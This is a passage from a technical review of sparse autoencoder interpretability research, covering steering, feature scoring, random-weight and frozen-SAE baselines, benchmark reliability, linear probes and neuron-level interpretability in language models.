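Templeton and colleagues compared activation, attribution and ablation on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude 3 Sonnet has to get from Bryant to California and from California to Sacramento. They measured each feature's effect on the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

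The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They look like steps in the inference, but someone would have had to read far down a list of the most active features to find them all. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

| Ten highest-ranked features by | Among the ten with the largest ablation effects |
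|---|---|
| Activation | 3 |
| Attribution | 8 |

Across this prompt and the earlier one about John wanting to be alone, the effect of ablating a feature correlated strongly with its attribution (0.81) but only weakly with its activation (0.12).

These features might matter for any question about Bryant, so the researchers changed the question to ask for his team's biggest rival (the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to work out the state.

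Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". The choice of alternative to the right answer matters because a feature that raises both answers equally has no effect on the difference between them. When they used other alternatives, they found features broadly related to trivia questions or places, which may only lead the model to continue with a city name. On some other prompts, the top features mostly reflected the input or the output rather than intermediate steps. The example is good evidence that activation is a poor guide to importance, but it doesn't show that one can usually read a model's reasoning from its features.

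### Steering

Steering sets the feature's activation to a chosen value c while the model runs:

x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Ablation is the case c = 0. Templeton and colleagues applied the change at every token and expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Setting the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

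These results test the labels in new cases, because the researchers had labeled the features from texts that activated them, then predicted what steering would do in conversations where the features were inactive. Steering takes more work than the other tests, because someone has to generate whole texts at several steering strengths and judge them.

The main weakness of steering is that it sets features to unnatural strengths. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the range of activations seen in the training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. At 100 times a feature's maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Steering therefore shows what a direction can make the model do, but not necessarily what the feature does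 at its usual strength.

Side effects begin well before that point. When Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B toward particular kinds of question, stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind but eventually made them less fluent. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any intervention, how stable a feature's effect will be across contexts and how much else it will change.

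### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines a score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most.

- **Input score:** the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20.
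- **Output score:** roughly, how much the probability of the most promoted of the 20 rises when the feature is strengthened on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model promotes forms of "primary" and also activates on that word. Its input score is 0.82, and its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 promotes forms of "hair" but has an input score of 0, so the tokens that activate it most are not forms of "hair". Its output score is 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

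Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, and output scores were high in the last third. Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing each feature's encoder weights with the token embeddings and its direction with the unembedding. Many features matched input tokens in the earliest layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. In the last layer, over half the features promoted a coherent set of tokens.

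Both of Arad and colleagues' scores were low in the middle layers, but the model may still use the features there. The California feature helped produce the answer "Sacramento", which is not a form of the word "California". A score based on a short list of promoted tokens could easily miss such an effect.

Choosing features by output score helps with steering, though less than the reported two- to threefold improvement suggests. Arad and colleagues measured that improvement on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered answers contain the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

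| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Result published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The threefold gain compares the last row with the first. The filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31 over the paper's own results for all features. Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so discarding a feature also drops its concept from the average. The filter may discard the feature for a concept that someone needs.

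Selecting features by how well they separate two groups of text has a similar drawback. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering with only the top-scoring features is suboptimal, and suggests adding related features produced by feature splitting.

### Does a clear label predict a useful feature?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could label its features and how well the features steered. The two measures had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared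 with 50 percent by chance.

They then selected features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence, defined as

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k,

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. They ranked features by the size of the change in C, whether it rose or fell, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE.

| Features selected by | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
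|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score. Calculated from the scores in the table, the increases are 41, 37 and 13 percent, or about 30 percent on average. Wang and colleagues seem to have reached the larger figure by dividing each difference by the score without selection.

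Interpretability had almost no correlation with how much an SAE gained from this selection (−0.069). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But they measured the gain as a percentage of the SAE's original steering score, so SAEs that already steered well had less room to improve. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a clearly labeled feature steers better than a vague one in the same dictionary. A change in confidence can identify influential features but not what they represent, because it doesn't show which tokens became more likely.

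### Removing a confound from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used features to separate a concept from a confound that matched it perfectly in the training data. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could make no mistakes by detecting gender alone. On a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and the profession only 61.9 percent.

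Their method, SHIFT, works in three steps, with an optional fourth:

1. Estimate each feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy and keep those with large effects. This gave 67 features.
2. Have a person read texts that activate each feature, along with the tokens it affects most, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women.
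3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table gives the results on the balanced set. The last column is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
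| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50 percent of the time here, so removing the features eliminated nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. As a check, the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender and removed those instead. Accuracy on profession was the same, 88.5 percent, so choosing features by human judgment worked as well as choosing them with the labels.

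As with backtracking and "wait", no ranking based on the biased biographies could have separated gender from profession. The researchers could separate them because they found their example texts in the Pile, where gender and profession don't always go together. An SAE that has learned separate features for a concept and a confound can therefore help researchers tell the two apart, even when their own data can't.

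The demonstration covers one pair of attributes in a very small model, and the researchers could easily tell that gender was irrelevant, which might be harder with a less familiar confound. The result validates the 55 removals only as a group, so some individual labels could be wrong. Later benchmarks turned the procedure into a score for comparing SAEs.

### An effect does not identify the concept

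Researchers often treat successful steering as confirmation that a feature's label is right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that Anthropic's work uses steering this way, so its case for the labels depends heavily on steering experiments. A change in the output shows that the feature matters, but steering can produce that change in more than one way.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait". Strengthening it can make the model write "wait" more often. In the model's training text, that word often comes before a correction, so the model may then write text that questions its previous step. Someone who had labeled the feature "reflection" would take this as proof that the label is right, although the feature may represent only the word. Ablation doesn't show whether the feature represents reflection or only the word either, since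 removing a feature for "wait" could also make corrections rarer.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could strengthen the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" or similar words. If the model still went back and revised its steps, those words could not fully explain the effect. The researcher could also remove the feature on problems where the model normally backtracks without using any of those words. If it backtracked as often as before, the feature would not be necessary for backtracking, even if strengthening it had produced text that looked reflective.

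## Comparison with random baselines, probes and single neurons

A high label score, such as 0.9, is evidence of a discovery only if artifacts score lower. Researchers check this with a null model, a system in which the thing they hope to find can't exist. Suppose 90 percent of the features from a trained language model pass some test, compared with 10 percent from a model with random weights. Passing then multiplies the odds that a feature came from the trained model by 9. If 87 percent of the random model's features pass too, the multiplier is 90/87, or about 1.03, so passing is almost no evidence of a discovery.

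Randomizing the language model's weights shows whether a score reflects anything the model learned, while randomizing parts of the SAE shows whether it reflects anything the SAE learned. Comparing the SAE with simpler tools, such as a classifier or a single neuron, shows whether an SAE was needed at all.

### Language models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and still found many single-token features, but automated label scores clearly separated the shuffled model from the trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

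They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of several altered versions. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. Another version used the model's weights from before training. A control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the embeddings no longer carried consistent information about the text.

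| Language model | Label scores (6.9 billion parameters) | Entropy of activation over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | About as high | Usually lower, and doesn't rise with depth |
| New random embedding each time | Near chance | High in all layers |

In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained version, but in the largest model the scores overlapped. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. The researchers could not usefully compare how well the reconstructions preserved the models' predictions, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

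The trained and random models still differed in the entropy described earlier, which is low when a feature's activation falls on only a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models kept responding to one or a few. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the control had the highest entropy and its features could not be described at all. Only the trained models combined high label scores with entropy that rose in later layers.

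Random models can produce readable features because text is already sparse. Suppose each token's embedding is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the few active entries of z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their outputs sparser whatever the input is. They leave open which effect matters more.

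Labels for features in a model with random weights can be correct. A feature labeled "the word 'file'" does respond to that word, but this doesn't show that the model learned it. The comparison also uses averages over 100 random features per SAE, so it isn't evidence that a random model would contain a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Nothing in random weights connects an English name to a Japanese one, so a feature that generalizes across wordings is much better evidence of learning than one with a high label score.

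### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. They trained three kinds of baseline on the same data as normal SAEs:

- Frozen Decoder: the features' directions are random and never change.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the thresholds and directions.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

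They then compared standard scores. The baselines scored 0.87 for automated labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, which classifies texts using the single most predictive feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. An edit transfers some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still predicts that people there speak French.

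These numbers suggest that an SAE with random parts is as good as a trained one, but they come from more than one baseline. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
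| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Among the baselines, the Frozen Decoder did best at probing and worst at editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE at editing but fell behind it at probing. Its features had an average label score of 0.88, while only about 30 percent of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

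Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the Frozen Decoder, whose directions were never trained, achieved 87 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. The researchers attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by luck. They also drew the directions to vary in the same ways as real activation vectors. With directions drawn evenly from all possibilities, the score was 0.669. A probing score of 0.69 for the best bridge feature in a dictionary would therefore be no evidence that the SAE had learned a bridge direction.

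The editing scores average how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. At that layer the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a useless one. In the table, the Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is also only slightly better than doing nothing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's 0.728 is the only result that needs explaining.

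### How much a cosine of 0.8 allows

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so only a tiny fraction of directions lie within 37 degrees of any given one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 features could reach a given direction exactly is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the Soft-Frozen Decoder must do well by combining nearly random directions efficiently.

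However, a feature can be useful without pointing exactly at a concept. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and s a concept's direction at right angles to it. The SAE can move the feature to

d = 0.8r + 0.6s,

which keeps the required cosine of 0.8 with r and has a cosine of 0.6 with s. That is far above the 0.02 expected by chance. Several features can also share the work. If five features with unrelated starting points all move toward s, their random parts mostly fail to line up while their learned parts add together. The sum of the five directions has a cosine of 0.86 with s.

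The researchers repeated the experiment with tighter limits on how far the directions could move, which helps show how much the learned part matters. The second column gives the highest cosine a feature can reach with a concept at right angles to its starting point. In the last row, the directions can't move at all, and the researchers drew them uniformly from all possible directions, unlike in the previous table.

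| Required cosine with the start | Highest cosine with the concept | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the probing and editing scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95. The last step, which removes the small amount of movement still allowed at 0.95, seems more informative. It lowers the editing score from 0.681 to 0.562 and the explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430. Most of what makes the Soft-Frozen Decoder good at editing therefore appears to come from learning, even though each direction stays close to its random start.

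The encoder is also trained in every row. Label scores and probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so they can't show whether the feature's direction is right. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well on the standard tests even when its individual directions are inaccurate. This matters for anyone who wants to steer with a single feature or compare its direction with one from another SAE, but it doesn't show that SAE training learns nothing.

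### When researchers know the true features

On artificial data, researchers can skip such indirect scores and compare the SAE's directions with the correct ones. In the simulation of 3,200 concepts described earlier, TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. Yet all four explained 71 percent of the variance, so comparing them by reconstruction alone would have shown no difference.

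Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common concepts but missed some of the most common ones. When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

This simulation may be harder than a real layer. It represents its concepts in just 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 concepts active at once. If the overlaps have random signs, the other 19 typically shift the reading for one concept by about 0.44. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active concepts of equal strength, the shift would be about 0.26. Better results would also be expected from the frequency threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet, because about 54 percent of the simulated concepts were more common than 1 in 3,200. TopK came fairly close to that share, but the other designs were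 far below it. Part of the gap may come from the criterion, since a feature can be labeled correctly even if its direction is inaccurate.

Real concepts also tend to occur together, which the simulation left out. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated and nested concepts. For each true direction, they found the most similar learned one. With k = 20, the average similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. However, TopK SAEs with frozen parts also came close to fully trained ones on Gemma's activations, so this result is not a reason to prefer TopK for real models.

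### Which benchmark scores to trust

If random SAEs can score well, the tests themselves may be at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. The audit tests, among other things, whether a score stays the same across repeated tests, whether it improves as an SAE trains, and whether it tracks true quality on artificial data.

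Two scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), failed badly. SCR, a benchmark based on the SHIFT procedure, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the researcher removes the features most related to that bias. TPP removes the features most important to a classifier for one category, such as one profession, and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work.

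With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs with only 10 features removed, its usual setting. Chanin's tests on artificial data included a perfect SAE built from the true directions, which scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP at its usual setting was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how well the SAEs matched the true directions.

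To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
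| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. Its threshold for one feature is about a ninth of the original's. On artificial data, when the target was a concept the SAE was wide enough to include, single-feature probing scores correlated at 0.70 with how accurately the SAEs had learned the true directions. Probing works less well for comparing good SAEs. With 16 features, almost all of them classified such concepts with over 99 percent accuracy, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

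In single-feature probing, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen baselines 0.69. That gap is smaller than 0.035, the smallest difference that single runs of the original test can detect. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but the trained SAE's score still had a standard deviation of 0.026 across them. The apparent tie may therefore be partly due to an insensitive test. Running the frozen baselines through sae-probes would be a good way to check.

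Even reliable scores can be too coarse to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were causal editing and two versions of sae-probes. The training comparisons all used one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the artificial data could not test label scores or editing, which need real text or a real model. An SAE's high rank on SAEBench is therefore a poor reason to trust a particular bridge feature from it.

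### Linear probes

A researcher who already has labeled texts about bridges could skip the SAE and train a classifier on the activation vectors. A linear probe multiplies the vector x by a learned list of weights w, adds a number b, and turns the result into a probability:

P(bridge) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)).

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Like a probe, an SAE's encoder multiplies the vector by a list of weights for each feature. A feature search uses the labels to pick the best-fitting of 65,000 existing lists, while training a probe uses them to create a new one. The SAE's main potential advantage is with very few labels, when a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the data and choosing one existing feature might be safer.

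In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained the ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and the other classifier on the SAE's features at that token. They also tried small datasets, unequal classes and incorrect labels. The classifier with SAE features did not beat the ordinary probe in any of these settings. Peng and colleagues describe the study in their *Position* paper, and the tasks later became the basis of sae-probes.

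AxBench gave a similar result on 500 concepts. Four methods detected concepts better than the SAE, including a linear probe and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE at steering, though Arad and colleagues later narrowed that gap using their output score.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the SAE losing some information when it computes its features from the activation vector. A classifier that uses only the features therefore has less information to work with.

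In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than simpler methods on a safety-related detection task, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. The decision reflected results on practical tasks, not a finding that SAE features are meaningless. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

Probes have many of the same problems as feature searches. A probe trained on comma-heavy travel guides can learn to detect commas, as the classifier in the SHIFT experiment learned to detect gender. High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that later layers use it. Still, a probe avoids the faults that come from the SAE, such as absorption, so it is a good standard to compare features against. If a probe detects 95 percent of held-out bridge passages and the best feature detects 60 percent with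 the same number of false positives, the information is in the layer and the feature is missing much of it.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that the results concern only one use of SAEs. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone has to name the concept first. An SAE produces a long list of possible concepts without being told what to look for, and the researcher can then pick out the ones relevant to a question.

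Their main example is a method that predicts how much attention news headlines get. The method trains an SAE on headline embeddings, selects the features that best predict engagement, and uses a language model to label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using topic models, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

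An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection. Once the researcher has a hypothesis about protests, a person or a language model can label the headlines directly, and the researcher can test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the feature missed half of the headlines about protests, the new labels would correct that. It also doesn't matter whether the language model the SAE was trained on learned the concept or the SAE picked up a pattern that was already in the text, because the hypothesis is about headlines.

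The random baselines matter much more for claims about the model itself. Peng and colleagues' other example is a study of how Claude writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggests that Claude plans its rhymes, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. The feature's label alone could not have shown this, because features in a random model can also get good labels.

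This defense of SAEs applies to finding flaws in the contrast set, such as the commas in the travel guides, but not to searching for a bridge feature, because that concept is already known. A ranked list of features can reveal these flaws, while a probe returns a single list of weights that doesn't show what contributes to it.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Neurons are an even simpler alternative, because they are already part of the model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with the model's neurons. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. At that correlation, a neuron accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in a feature's activation, so most features were not copies of single neurons. The comparison doesn't show whether the neurons themselves can be interpreted, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that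 they can't.

Several studies in late 2026 argue that neurons are much more interpretable than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, working at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and changes in how models are built.

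The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron can have an understandable job without being a good detector of any concept a person would search for. Cammarata says neurons start responding to additional, related text during training. One started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". This history explains the combination, but a researcher using the neuron to find texts about home repairs would still get false positives on unrelated words with "iy".

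The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9 percent. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and described each one. A judge given a description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, and a language model given the description could write passages that activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

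The 95 percent figure comes from comparing activating passages with random text, which is too easy a test, as it is for SAE labels. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. That may be enough to explain what the model does, since Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence, but specificity at lower activations remains uncertain.

Other models seem to need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, compared with 7.8 percent in the Goodfire study. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. So explaining one prediction of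 a large model can require reading a very large number of neurons, even if each one is readable.

Some of the disagreement about neurons comes from whether researchers look at their inputs or their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the two inputs would call it polysemantic, but its output is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time.

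A neuron like this could be useful for steering but bad at detecting a subject. The tests of practical uses in Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, partly fit that pattern. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

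Even if single neurons are readable, SAEs would still be needed for the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably store overlapping concepts in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, SAEs are suited to the residual stream and single neurons to MLP layers. The low correlations from 2024 would also be less surprising, since a direction in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many readable neurons.

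An advantage of using neurons in a concept search is that they don't depend on an SAE's width, sparsity or random seed. A researcher can rank them with the same contrast set and scores, but artifacts from the texts remain.

### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no fixed list of units. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from that text, rewarding descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Their systems explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance, and the descriptions need no separate labeling step. In a replication of the rhyming experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, then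 steered Claude with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. This altered the rhyme about half the time. The general theme of a description is usually right, but it can contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Before the main training, the researchers train both copies on summaries of the preceding text, and this alone explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance. A description that mentions a bridge may therefore be partly a guess about the text, so it needs the same tests as a candidate feature, both on new wordings and on the model's output.
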